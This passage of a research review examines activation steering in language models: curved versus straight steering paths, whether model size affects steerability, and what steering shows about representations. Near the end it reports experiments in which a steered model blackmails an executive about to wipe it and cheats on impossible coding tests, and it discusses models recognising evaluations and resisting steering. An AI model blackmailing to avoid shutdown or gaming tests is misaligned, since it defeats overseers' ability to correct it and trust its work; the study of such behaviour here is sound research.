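They first fitted a curve, called the activation manifold, to the activations. For each question, they recorded the activation at layer 28 of 32 and kept the 64 dimensions with the most variation. They averaged the activations for questions whose correct answer was Monday, then did the same for Tuesday and so on, which gave one centre per answer. Finally, they drew a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces, through the centres in order.

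They then built a second curve from the model's outputs. For each question, the output is a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer and one for everything else. When the correct answer is Friday, the model gives most of the probability to Friday and most of the rest to Thursday and Saturday, so these lists also form a loop in calendar order. To measure the distance between two lists p and q, the researchers took the square root of every probability:

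d(p, q) = (1/√2) ‖√p − √q‖

This is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 if the two lists are identical and 1 if they have no possible answer in common. The probabilities in each list sum to 1, so their square roots form a vector of length 1, which is a point on a sphere. The behaviour manifold is the spline through the average lists.

Before steering, the researchers compared distances along the activation curve with distances along the behaviour curve. For weekdays, the two correlated at 0.99. Straight-line distances between activations correlated less well with distances along the behaviour curve, at 0.89. The gap is small because the straight-line distance between two points on a circle always grows with the distance around it. Ages are a sharper test because their curve bends enough to bring distant ages close together. For ages, the correlation was 0.999 for distances along the activation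 curve and 0.36 for straight-line distances.

To steer the model, they moved the activation between the centres of every pair of answers in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the curve. At each step they replaced the model's activation with the point on the path and ran the remaining layers. Along the curve, probability passed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. On the straight line, it jumped between answers that were not neighbours, which the researchers call "teleportation". Near the midpoint, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single answer.

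They measured how unnatural each path was by its output energy. At every step, this takes the distance from the output p to the nearest point q on the behaviour manifold, using

−log Σ √pᵢ √qᵢ

and then adds up these distances along the whole path. For weekdays the energy was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. Over the four tasks, the curved paths were 2.8 times better on average.

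The straight and curved paths start and end at the same points and differ only in between. If a researcher only wants to change the answer from Monday to Thursday, a straight step of exactly the right length works as well as the curve, and it doesn't matter that the step skips Tuesday. The curve helps when the researcher wants an intermediate value or doesn't know the right length in advance. The second case is common because researchers apply one vector to many inputs and choose its multiplier by trial and error.

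### Working backwards from behaviour

The researchers also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the behaviour manifold and used an optimiser to search for activations that would produce each output on it, calling the result the pullback path. If the shape of the activation curve were irrelevant to behaviour, we would have no particular reason to expect the search to recover it. For weekdays, the pullback path matched the curved route with an R² of 0.77 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.42 for a straight line.

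| Task | Distance correlation, curve / straight | Output energy, curve / straight | Match to the curved route (R²), pullback / straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

This is the best evidence in the study that the curvature matters, because the search began with outputs. However, the optimiser could change only 32 of the 64 dimensions used to fit the activation curve, which probably made it easier for the path it found to match the curve. In the case of ages, even the pullback path matched the curve rather poorly.

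### Three ways to measure distance

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the problem of steering is to choose the right geometry, of which a straight line is one case. They express this with a metric, a rule that assigns a length to every small step depending on where the step begins. If π(t) is a path through activation space and π̇(t) is its velocity, the path's length is

L = ∫ √( π̇(t)ᵀ G(π(t)) π̇(t) ) dt

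The matrix G is the metric. A geodesic is the shortest path between two points under a metric, and each choice of G produces a different way of steering.

**The flat metric** is G = I, the identity matrix. Every step has its ordinary length, so geodesics are straight lines.

**The density metric** makes travel expensive where natural activations are rare:

G(h) = I / (α e^(−E(h)) + β)

E is low where natural activations are common and high where they are rare, so e^(−E(h)) measures how densely they fill the region around h. Suppose this density is 1 on the weekday circle and 0 elsewhere, with α = 1 and β = 0.01 (α here is a constant, not the steering multiplier). A step on the circle then keeps almost its ordinary length, while a step off it counts as ten times longer. The straight line from Monday to Thursday goes from an ordinary length of 1.95 to about 19.5 under this metric. The route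 around the circle stays at about 2.7, so it is now much shorter than the straight line.

**The pullback metric** measures a step by its effect on the output:

G(h) = J(h)ᵀ g J(h) + εI

J(h) is the Jacobian, the matrix whose entries give how much each output probability changes when each entry of the activation changes slightly. The matrix g measures distance between outputs, and the small constant ε gives nonzero length to steps that do not affect the output. The shortest path under this metric changes the output as directly as possible while keeping it natural.

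The density and pullback metrics vary from point to point, unlike Park and colleagues' causal inner product, so their geodesics can bend. Where natural activations lie along a line, the density metric also gives a straight path. Wurgaft and colleagues count the additive effect on log-odds that Bigelow and colleagues measured as one such case. Successful straight-line steering therefore cannot refute the geometric view in general. Researchers can only test it one concept at a time, by measuring how much the path bends and checking whether following the bend improves steering.

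### Surfaces that the model builds from a prompt

A circle of months could come from the training text, so the team also tested a structure that the model had never seen. They assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5-by-5 grid and gave the model a long list of the words visited by a random walk across it. The model learned from this list to predict neighbouring words, and its activations formed a curved sheet in the shape of the grid. The team fitted a surface to the sheet and found that moving along one of its coordinates changed the row that the model predicted but barely changed the column, while moving along the other did the opposite. Straight-line steering again jumped from one end to the other. Distances along the surface had a correlation of 0.99 with distances between outputs, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances. On a larger grid wrapped into a cylinder, the correlations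 were 0.99 and 0.81.

The last experiment used video. The team trained a small network to predict the next frame in a simulation of a car building up speed to escape from a valley, then steered the network's representation of the car's position. When they steered along the curve, the decoded frames showed the car moving smoothly up the hill. When they steered along the straight line, the car blurred and then appeared suddenly at its destination. These frames are more convincing than the distance correlations, which were 0.99 for the curve and 0.06 for straight lines. The researchers calculated the "behaviour" here from the distance between an activation and the average activation for each position, so the activation and behaviour curves partly share their data.

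### Moving a bell curve

The weekday experiments can identify a wrong intermediate output only by comparing it with the model's usual outputs. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) used a task where the correct intermediate output is known exactly. They gave Llama 3.2 1B a list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). This model has a separate token for every number from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities show the whole distribution it predicts. After about 100 numbers, the prediction closely matched the real distribution.

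The researchers collected activations for distributions with means from 300 to 700 and a standard deviation of 100, and found that the activations formed a smooth, bent curve. They then tried to steer the model from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. The straight method added half the difference between the mean activations for 300 and 700. This moved the predicted mean as intended, but it also made the distribution much wider, so the prediction became less certain. Following the curve moved the mean and kept the standard deviation close to 100.

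The bell shape alone does not explain the widening. The researchers steered the last layer, where, by Park and colleagues' equation, moving the activation in a straight line averages the logarithms of the probabilities. Averaging the logarithms of two perfect bell curves with means of 300 and 700, each with a standard deviation of 100, gives a bell curve with a mean of 500 and the same standard deviation. The widening must come from something this calculation omits. For example, the model rescales its activations just before the output, and its predictions are not perfect bell curves, especially far from the mean. The bend in the curve is real, but it may reflect the details of this model more than the nature of the concept.

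The model also makes wide predictions without steering. When Sarfati and colleagues abruptly changed the mean of the numbers from 300 to 700, the model soon predicted the new mean, but its distribution widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. An activation that misses the target can therefore still resemble a state that the model enters when the evidence changes.

At every layer, a set of linear probes identified the mean with 87% to 99% accuracy. But a probe trained to tell 300 from 350 became less accurate on pairs of means further along the curve, because the direction that separates the means gradually turned. When the researchers steered along these turning directions, the spread stayed about right between 300 and 500 but not over the whole range. They note that all their evidence comes from numbers, and that natural language seldom has such a clear scale.

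### Does anything lie between Monday and Tuesday?

A spline through the seven weekday points also passes through the space between them, even if the model represents nothing there. Engels and colleagues had some evidence that the points in between are meaningful, because in Mistral 7B "very late on Monday" shifted the activation slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this directly in *Spokes, not a Ring* and concluded that the weekday circle is really seven separate states.

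Moving activations around the circle at a steady speed at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed the output near each day but changed it quickly in between. Small changes at layer 2 also had the weakest effect on layer 28 around the seven days, and these stable regions extended inwards and outwards from the circle like the spokes of a wheel. Earlier studies had found that natural activations tend to lie in stable regions of this kind, so the pattern suggests that the model does not normally operate in the gaps between them.

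Time of day does not fill the gaps between the days either. In sentences such as "It was 9:00 on Monday", the hour moved the activation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much. Pushing the activation around the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for a train, but pushing it in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one or two hours. Gupta and colleagues also checked almost 50,000 web excerpts that ended in the name of a day, and the activations again formed seven clusters with empty space between them.

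These results are compatible with the success of manifold steering at layer 28, where Gupta and colleagues also saw a smoother response, but they suggest a different reason for it. The curved path may work because it passes close to the real states for Tuesday and Wednesday, even if the points between those states have no meaning. A continuous curve remains more plausible for ages or the mean of a bell curve, where intermediate values exist. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) also describes separate stable regions, including some for refusal and for different languages, in which later layers partly correct a disturbed activation. Its findings allow for both separate regions and continuous curves, since very similar activations might still lie on a curve inside one region.

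A further difficulty comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes many of the researchers behind manifold steering. The paper studied how the same Llama model answers "What month is six months after August?" At layer 18, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, rather than rotating August halfway around the circle of months. It uses the same 28 neurons as for ordinary sums, and later converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from a month question into a plain addition prompt, the model gave the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases (counting answers that were exactly 100 too high) and never named a month.

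At the token where the model gives its answer, the circle does not reliably appear until layers 22 to 25. Manifold steering at layer 28 therefore acts on an answer the model has already worked out, and reveals little about the reasoning that led to it. Feucht and colleagues found that the model represents the sum on several circles at once, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and that changing the positions on those circles changed the answers to questions about months. So curved structure did matter during the addition, but the calendar would not have suggested the right curves.

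### From weekdays to refusal

Wurgaft and colleagues make a much broader claim than their experiments support. They suggest that the well-known faults of straight-line steering, including incoherent text, unreliable effects and unwanted side effects, come from treating a curved space as flat. Most researchers who steer models want to change behaviours such as refusal or sycophancy. These behaviours have no agreed order of intermediate values through which to draw a spline, and they show up over whole replies instead of in one token. The team says that it has not tested them, and that its method depends on knowing in advance how a concept's values relate to one another. Other researchers have since tried to fit curves without that knowledge.

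The faults may also have other causes, such as overlap between concepts. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) also blame curvature when steering backfires, but they use the word for how much the model's performance on a behaviour bends as the steering vector changes. This curvature can vary sharply even if the concept lies on a straight line.

Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) come closest to a test on open-ended behaviour in *PersonaManifold*. They gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters about 2,000 personas, such as a paediatrician who avoids conflict, and recorded the activations as each persona answered 40 questions. They linked each persona to its nearest neighbours and measured distance by the shortest route through this network, which keeps to regions where real personas lie. They tested this distance by using it to predict which of two personas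 would behave more like a third, a task where guessing is right half the time. In Llama 3.1 8B, straight-line distance was right 62.1% of the time and the network distance 68.2%. They also report that steering along these routes produced more consistent intermediate characters than steering along straight lines, mainly where the route bent most.

Xu and colleagues also tried a flat distance that stretches some directions and shrinks others in the same way everywhere, much as the causal inner product does. It was right 64.3% of the time. About a third of the improvement in Llama therefore came from a better choice of straight-line distance, and the rest came from letting the measure of distance change from place to place.

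## The case that model size decides, and what the measurements show

The straight-line and curved views both attribute steering's success to the shape of a model's activations. A third view attributes it to the model's size. Some supporters of this view expect steering to fail as models grow, because a larger model will recover from a weak intervention and become incoherent under a strong one. Others expect steering to become easier, because larger models represent concepts more cleanly.

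### The closing window

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 post, makes the pessimistic case about methods that add a single vector. It describes steering as working only between two limits on its strength. Below the lower limit, the model ignores the vector or recovers from its effect, and above the upper limit, the model's text becomes incoherent. If the limits move towards each other as models become more capable, eventually no strength will work. The post compares weak steering to an intrusive thought, which people find unpleasant but seldom act on, and strong steering to a delusion, which harms a person's thinking in general.

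The author's main concern is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Some developers hope to steer a model into believing a test is a real situation. The first clear signs of evaluation awareness came with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, and by September 2025 it was complicating outside tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The author thinks resistance to steering could grow just as fast.

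The evidence for the lower limit comes from *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used directions from sparse autoencoders to push models towards unrelated topics while the models answered questions. Occasionally a model broke off to say something like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question, even though the researchers were still adding the vector. Llama 3.3 70B made explicit recoveries at a rate of 3.8%, which is far too rare to close the window on its own, and smaller Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models made them less often. AE Studio's summary of the project, *Endogenous Steering Resistance*, calls the link with size preliminary because the team tested few models. The researchers could also make recovery more common through prompting or fine-tuning, so it depends on training as well as size.

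The post tested both limits together in an experiment that Claude ran on Google's Gemma 3 models. The steering vector was the difference between the activations at "owl" and "hawk" in the sentence "The caracara is a(n) owl/hawk". The models had to say what type of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon). At each steering strength, the experiment measured how often the answer contained "owl" and how well the model did on five simple Python questions. The smaller models called the caracara an owl at strengths that left much of their coding ability intact, while the larger ones became incoherent before they ever gave that answer.

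The test was repeated on the three smaller models with two more questions, one about Australia's capital and one about a planet. The vectors for these questions were built from the correct answer and a wrong one, such as Canberra and Sydney. The window was again narrower in larger models.

The author does not claim much for these results. Steering worked worse than expected even in absolute terms. The author's best guess is that making a model state a specific falsehood is unusually hard, and that inexperience at steering may have contributed. Larger models may store a well-known fact redundantly across many layers, which would make it harder to change with a single vector. A model's vague suspicion that it is being tested might be easier to change. The author also built each vector from very few examples, so the vectors were probably noisy.

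One reader replied that the test used the crudest form of steering. Larger models might have more complicated activation manifolds, so that a straight push leaves them sooner, or they might need better vectors. In either case, the window closes only if methods cannot improve as models grow, and the post gives no reason to think they cannot. Another reader, who steers using directions derived from a model's weights, reported no clear limit in Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. The author agreed that better methods might work but objected that developers would have to keep finding them for each new generation of models. That is a reasonable concern about relying on steering for safety, but it is a much weaker claim than that size decides whether steering works.

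### The optimistic form

Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, reached the opposite conclusion, finding newer and larger models more steerable. They extracted concept directions with a supervised learning algorithm, the Recursive Feature Machine. The study appeared in *Science* in February 2026. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, it covered 512 concepts in five classes, including fears, moods and places, and its models included versions of Llama and DeepSeek.

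Steering could plausibly work better in larger models. They usually have wider activations, and doubling the width reduces the accidental overlap between random directions by about 30%. They may also learn more general concepts, which would make a vector from one set of examples work better on another. However, a larger model may use its extra dimensions to represent more features, which would restore some of the overlap. Comparing newer, larger models with older, smaller ones also mixes the effect of size with the effects of different training data and methods.

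The result may also depend on the steering method. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) tested the same 512 concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. They kept the data and the learning algorithm fixed and changed only which of the last four prompt tokens they read the activations from. The share of concepts they could steer ranged from 27% to 61%, depending on the token. No token was best for every type of concept. One worked for about 75% of fears and 73% of moods, while another worked for 10% of fears and 99% of moods.

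The earlier study used the same one of these tokens at every layer, which gave a 49% success rate in this model. Davarmanesh and colleagues instead chose a token for each layer, picking the one with the most attention to the part of the prompt describing the concept. This raised success to 78%. Replacing the yes-or-no training labels with a measure of that attention, and choosing the layers in a similar way, raised it to about 95%. So an 8-billion-parameter model that seemed steerable toward only half the concepts could be steered toward nearly all of them. If the original method suited larger models better, some of their advantage came from the method. A 95% success rate also leaves larger models little room to do better on this benchmark.

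### Four model families

Comparing models within one family removes some of the differences other than size, since the models share a developer and a broadly similar design. Researchers have done this for several families, and the results conflict.

*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* used multiple-choice questions about whether to refuse a harmful request. The researchers added the refusal vector at each layer in turn and recorded the largest change in how often the model chose the matching answer. They described the results with a curve:

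y = 0.081 + 2.4 e^(−0.42x)

Here y is the peak effect and x is the model's size in billions of parameters. The curve gives about 0.21 at 7B, 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 at 70B, so almost all of the decline happens between the two smaller models. The curve has three adjustable constants and only three models to fit, so it could match almost any decline that levels off. Extended down to 1B, it predicts a change in probability of about 1.7, which is impossible.

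The researchers suggest that a larger model does more computation after the steered layer, which weakens the vector's effect. This is a version of the lower limit in the closing-window argument, but the experiment cannot test it because the researchers did not try a range of strengths. They list stronger vectors as a next step. How much the models refused before steering may matter too. Steering away from refusal worked better than steering towards it at all three sizes, and the researchers suspect that safety training had already brought the models close to maximum refusal. If that training had left the larger models closer to the maximum, the same steering would have changed their answers less.

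Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), who include the Llama 2 study's lead author, did vary the steering strength in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*. They steered Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters using vectors for personality traits, political bias and safety-related behaviours such as honesty and power-seeking. On questions like those used to build the vectors, both sizes reached the same peak effect. Positive steering helped the 8B model at multipliers from 0 to 2, and the 70B model at multipliers from 0 to 6.

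The range of multipliers widens with model size, but the range of relative strengths may not. Hao and colleagues observe that the 70B curve resembles the 8B curve stretched sideways, as we would expect if the same multiplier were a weaker push in the larger model.

The side effects were mixed as well. On open-ended questions, the 8B model's coherence fell faster than the larger model's as the multiplier grew, although the vectors had no obvious effect on the intended behaviour in either model. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, steering hurt the larger model's score more. With vectors built from 89 examples and a multiplier of 2, its score fell by 8.4% relative to its unsteered score, while the 8B model's rose by 3.7%. This conflicts with the researchers' general conclusion that steering damages larger models less.

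The Pythia models come in more sizes, and EleutherAI trained them all on the same data to allow comparisons of this kind. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) used 23 pairs of opposing answers, such as "hot" and "cold". For each pair, Billa made a difference-in-means vector, added it at each layer, and recorded the largest increase in the target word's probability.

| Pythia model | Concepts counted as steerable | Average increase in probability |
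|---|---|---|
| 160M | 5 of 23 | 0.011 |
| 410M | 6 of 23 | 0.038 |
| 1B | 7 of 23 | 0.022 |
| 2.8B | 9 of 23 | 0.030 |
| 6.9B | 9 of 23 | 0.037 |

The number of steerable concepts rises with model size and then levels off. However, a concept is counted as steerable based on a prediction: in some layer, applying the model's output step directly to the activations must give the correct word for more than 10% of prompts. A model that can't answer the prompts correctly can't score well on this measure, so part of the rise probably reflects larger models answering more of them correctly. The measured effect of steering does not rise steadily. It was as large at 410 million parameters as at 6.9 billion, and the roughly 3.4-fold increase that Billa reports depends on using the smallest model as the baseline.

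In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) compared OLMo 2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on longer text. They wanted examples of bad behaviour for training safety classifiers, so they steered towards toxicity, sycophancy, hallucination and answers unfaithful to a source document. They extracted the steering vectors by four methods, including contrastive activation addition and the Recursive Feature Machine, and tried ten strengths. They scored the replies for the intended behaviour, coherence and variety, and combined the scores in a harmonic mean, which is low if any one score is low.

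The 7B model did significantly better in 8 of the 16 combinations of behaviour and method, the 32B model did significantly better in 2, and the other 6 were inconclusive. Deshpande and colleagues limit the finding to OLMo. They used the same multipliers for both models, although the models' activations may differ in length. They also added vectors at every layer, so a deeper model received more additions. The 32B model might have done better with multipliers chosen for it.

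Second-hand reports also show no consistent trend with model size. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites one study in which steering effectiveness varied irregularly with size and another in which larger models were not necessarily easier to steer.

### An audit of the apparent trend

The multiplier α is a poor basis for comparing models. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), vectors from linear probes needed multipliers about 20 times larger than difference-in-means vectors did to have similar effects in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probe vectors worked at less than a twentieth of the multipliers used in the other two models. All three models are small, so differences in size can hardly explain the gap. A researcher who used the same multiplier for all three would have concluded that some of them could not be steered.

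Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, investigated how choices like this could create a false relationship with size. They tested 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They first added an unscaled difference-in-means vector, using the same multiplier and relative depth in every model, and measured the probability of the first token of the target word. In five Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B, the effect grew with every increase in size, so it looked like an ability that emerges as models grow.

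The first problem was that the same multiplier could push more than twice as hard in one model as in another. The length of the unscaled vector varied between 0.12 and 0.27 of the activation's length, with no consistent relationship to model size. Wu, Zhao and Chen corrected for this by scaling each vector to a chosen relative strength.

They also changed the readout, because a vector may raise the probability of "Paris" by promoting cities in general rather than Paris specifically. For Paris, the new measure was the log-probability of associated words, such as "France" and "Eiffel", minus the log-probability of words associated with a matched concept, Tokyo. A concept passed only if its own vector raised this difference, the matched concept's vector lowered it, and random vectors did neither.

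The remaining problem was which layer and strength to use. At a fixed depth of two-thirds and a relative strength of 1, the share of concepts that passed jumped up and down from one model to the next. The researchers then divided 24 concepts into four groups, found the layer and strength that worked best on three of them, and measured the effect on the fourth, repeating this until every group had served as the test. The best depth was about 0.8 for every Qwen3 model, so the original depth had been too shallow. As strength increased, the effect rose to a peak and then fell, and the strength at which it peaked differed between models.

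| Qwen3 model | Concepts passing, fixed operating point | Concepts passing, selected operating point | Average effect, selected operating point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50% | 71% | 9.4 |
| 1.7B | 88% | 100% | 17.2 |
| 4B | 25% | 79% | 6.9 |
| 8B | 50% | 79% | 13.2 |
| 14B | 25% | 75% | 13.1 |

The fixed-point figures come from an earlier test of eight concepts, so the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable. But a reader could have concluded from the fixed-point results alone that steering collapses in larger models, and from the simple recipe's results that it improves. When the researchers selected the operating point on separate concepts, steering had a statistically significant effect at every size. The effect grew by 0.31 for each doubling in size, but the 95% interval (−0.11 to +0.73) includes zero, so the trend was not significant.

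To find out which choice had created the original trend, they kept the new readout and tried all four combinations of scaled or unscaled vectors and fixed or selected operating points. None showed a significant trend. The apparent growth had appeared only with unscaled vectors, the first-token readout and a fixed operating point together. Correcting the readout alone removed the trend's statistical significance, but the slope was still +0.22, with an interval that only just included zero.

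### Why this does not prove that size is irrelevant

The corrected analysis gives a positive slope, but the data are consistent with either no slope or a moderate positive one. Model size doubles about 4.5 times between 0.6B and 14B, so a slope at the top of the interval would increase the effect by 3.3 over that range, compared with an average effect of 12. Wu, Zhao and Chen estimate that ruling out a slope of about 0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models. They describe their result as no detectable trend and say it isn't evidence that steerability stays constant.

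Even that interval probably understates the uncertainty, because the researchers calculated it by resampling the concepts while keeping the same five models. Qwen trained those models separately, and the drop from 17.2 at 1.7B to 6.9 at 4B suggests that they differ in more than size. An ordinary regression on the five averages in the table gives almost the same slope, but its 95% interval runs from roughly −4 to +4 per doubling, so five models are too few to rule out a strong trend in either direction.

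Above 14 billion parameters, the results are harder to interpret. The average effect was 22.9 in Gemma 2 27B but only 7.1 in Qwen2.5 72B, 5.5 in Mistral Small 24B, 4.9 in Qwen3 32B and 4.5 in Llama 3.1 70B. All five are significantly above zero, which counts against the idea that steering stops working at these sizes. But three are lower than the effect in any smaller model, and the drop from 11.0 in Llama 3.1 8B to 4.5 in the 70B version could suggest that steering weakens with size.

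The researchers warn against such comparisons because they ran the large models at reduced numerical precision and tried fewer layers and strengths in them. Precision seems to matter little, since the effect in Qwen3 32B was 4.9 in one format and 4.3 in the other. The smaller search may matter more, though it included the depth of 0.8, which was selected for every smaller Qwen3 model. So the audit doesn't rule out a real decline in the largest models.

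Steering at the same relative strength may also affect the computation differently in two models. The 24 concepts were mostly things like cities, people and objects. In Qwen3 8B, the average effect was 20.4 for objects but 7.5 for abstract concepts such as freedom. A relationship with size might therefore look different for refusal or honesty, which matter more to developers.

The audit gives good reason to doubt that size is the deciding factor. Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, had an average effect of 29.4, more than four times that of Qwen3 4B. The three smaller Llama models, at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, had effects of 11.0, 13.1 and 11.0. Differences between similarly sized models from different families were much larger than any trend with size that the researchers could detect within a family. In the tool-calling experiments, straight-line steering worked in models from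 4 to 27 billion parameters, which is also consistent with size not being the deciding factor.

Another test bears on the claim that larger models represent concepts more cleanly. The researchers trained linear probes to read the latitude and longitude of 45 cities from each model's activations. The probes worked in all 17 models, but they were no better overall in the largest. They explained 53% of the variation in latitude and 67% in longitude in Qwen3 0.6B, compared with 58% and 45% in Qwen2.5 72B. This test covers only one kind of information, and probe scores don't measure how well steering works, but the results don't show a clearer linear map of location in larger models.

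### Steering in a production model

All of these comparisons use models whose weights are public. Researchers outside a company cannot normally add vectors to its closed models, so evidence about large commercial models comes mainly from the companies that make them. The *Science* team, for example, could not test its method on Claude, according to UC San Diego.

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed report. Anthropic researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 after having it write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, subtracted the average across all the emotions, and projected out the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text. The results were ordinary steering vectors, and the researchers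 reported all steering strengths relative to the average length of the activations.

In one scenario, Claude acts as a company's email assistant. It learns that an executive named Kyle may be about to wipe it, and that he is having an affair. Adding the "desperate" vector at a relative strength of 0.05 led the model to blackmail him in 72% of trials, and subtracting it reduced the rate to 0%. Adding the "calm" vector reduced the rate to 0%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66%.

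The researchers also gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. As they raised the strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to +0.1, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to 70%. In one example, the steered model cheated without any sign of desperation in its text.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) raises a doubt about what these vectors represent. Simple averages of word vectors reproduce much of the evidence that the model's activations encode emotions, even for stories that never name the emotion, because the surrounding vocabulary indicates it. This criticism does not apply to the steering results.

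A push equal to 5% of the activation's length changed complicated behaviour in a model that was among the most capable when Anthropic studied it. This is hard to reconcile with the prediction that weak pushes will have little effect on large models, at least for emotions. It does not test the prediction about false beliefs, the subject of the owl experiment. Sofroniew and colleagues did not run the same tests on a smaller Claude model, so their results cannot show whether the usable range widens or narrows with model size.

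Their experiments suggest that incoherence isn't the only reason for the upper limit. With the "angry" vector, blackmail was most common at a strength of about 0.025 and declined at higher strengths. At 0.1, the model could still write a clear message, but the steering toward anger was too strong for it to bargain. Instead of threatening to reveal the affair, it told the whole company, which left it with nothing to threaten Kyle with.

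## What a successful intervention proves about a representation

Adding a "desperate" vector led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail an executive in most trials. A concept is readable if a probe can recover it from the activations, and steerable if pushing the activations along some direction changes the output. A direction is used if the model's own computation depends on it without intervention. The blackmail result shows that desperation is steerable, but it does not establish that the model uses a desperation direction when choosing what to do. Researchers often take steering results as evidence of such use.

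### An edit that the model computes from

Researchers can most easily show that a model uses a representation when they know what the next step of the computation should be. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on an invented game with eight states. Each state has a position, which depends only on which moves have occurred, and a hidden bit, which also depends on their order. The model reads a list of moves and writes the state after each one.

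The researchers changed the activation at the token where the model had just written the hidden bit, but left the token itself unchanged. They added the average difference between activations for the two values of the bit, restricted to 16 dimensions. In any position, some moves flip the bit and others preserve it. If the edit turns a 1 into a 0, the next bit should be 0 after a move that preserves it and 1 after a move that flips it. A vector that only pushed the model towards writing 0 could not produce both results.

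The next bit followed the edited state in 80% of cases in one version of the game and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits in the same number of dimensions. The researchers also pasted in real activations from other runs in which a different bit had come next. The model still applied the current move in 80% and 90% of cases, instead of copying the other run's next bit.

The bit was also perfectly readable at that token in the original model and in a version that Shih and colleagues had fine-tuned only on final answers. This is unsurprising, since the bit was in the text. But the same edit left the next bit at chance in both models. So although the bit was readable in all three models, only the one trained to write out each state used it.

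An ordinary steering vector had a similar effect on the output, although it changed the representation differently. The researchers built a function vector, which averages the outputs of a few influential attention heads, and it produced the intended next state in 64% of new cases. It was about twice as long as the successful edit, and only 6% to 13% of its squared length lay in the 16 dimensions that the edit had changed. Later layers may convert it into the same change as the edit, but we cannot tell whether they do from its effect on the output.

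### Steering with unnaturally long vectors

Shih and colleagues then tested function vectors on ordinary language tasks. They gave Qwen2.5 7B ten examples of putting verbs into the past tense, and Llama 3.1 8B ten examples of translating English words into Spanish. They made a shuffled version of each prompt, with the same answers attached to the wrong words, and tried to restore the right answer by changing the model's internal state as it processed the shuffled prompt. If steering recreates the state that the correct prompt produces, then copying in that state should restore the right answer, and so should a steering vector no longer than the natural difference between the correct and shuffled prompts' states.

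The researchers replaced the last token's activation with the one from the correct prompt at every remaining layer, which made the right answer win on all 64 test prompts. They gave this improvement a score of 1 and measured the other interventions against it. Copying the activation at a single layer had almost no effect, scoring 0.014 in Qwen and −0.015 in Llama. The steering vector scored 0.544 in Qwen and 0.824 in Llama, but it was 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When the researchers shortened it to the natural length, it also had almost no effect, scoring 0.007 in Qwen and 0.017 in Llama.

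The single-layer failure shows that the steering vector is not a copy of the model's natural state at that layer. It does not rule out an internal state for the task, because attention can still carry information from the shuffled examples to the last token after the edit. The attention heads that supplied the vector are also in later layers than the one where the researchers added it, so the model may not have identified the task by that depth.

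A vector this long might work simply because it is a large push. To check, the researchers stretched other directions to the same length.

| Direction added | Qwen2.5 7B, past tense | Llama 3.1 8B, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector for the task | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Natural change for the same prompt | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural change from other prompts | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Steering vector for a different task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
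| Random direction | 0.175 | −0.316 |

In Llama, only the task's own vector worked. In Qwen, a vector for a different task worked at least as well as the past-tense vector, so the past-tense vector's success is little evidence of a direction for the past tense. Many steering studies use random vectors as their only control, and with that control alone, the past-tense vector would have looked specific to its task. The two experiments differ in task, layer and strength as well as model, so they do not show that Llama is generally more selective than Qwen.

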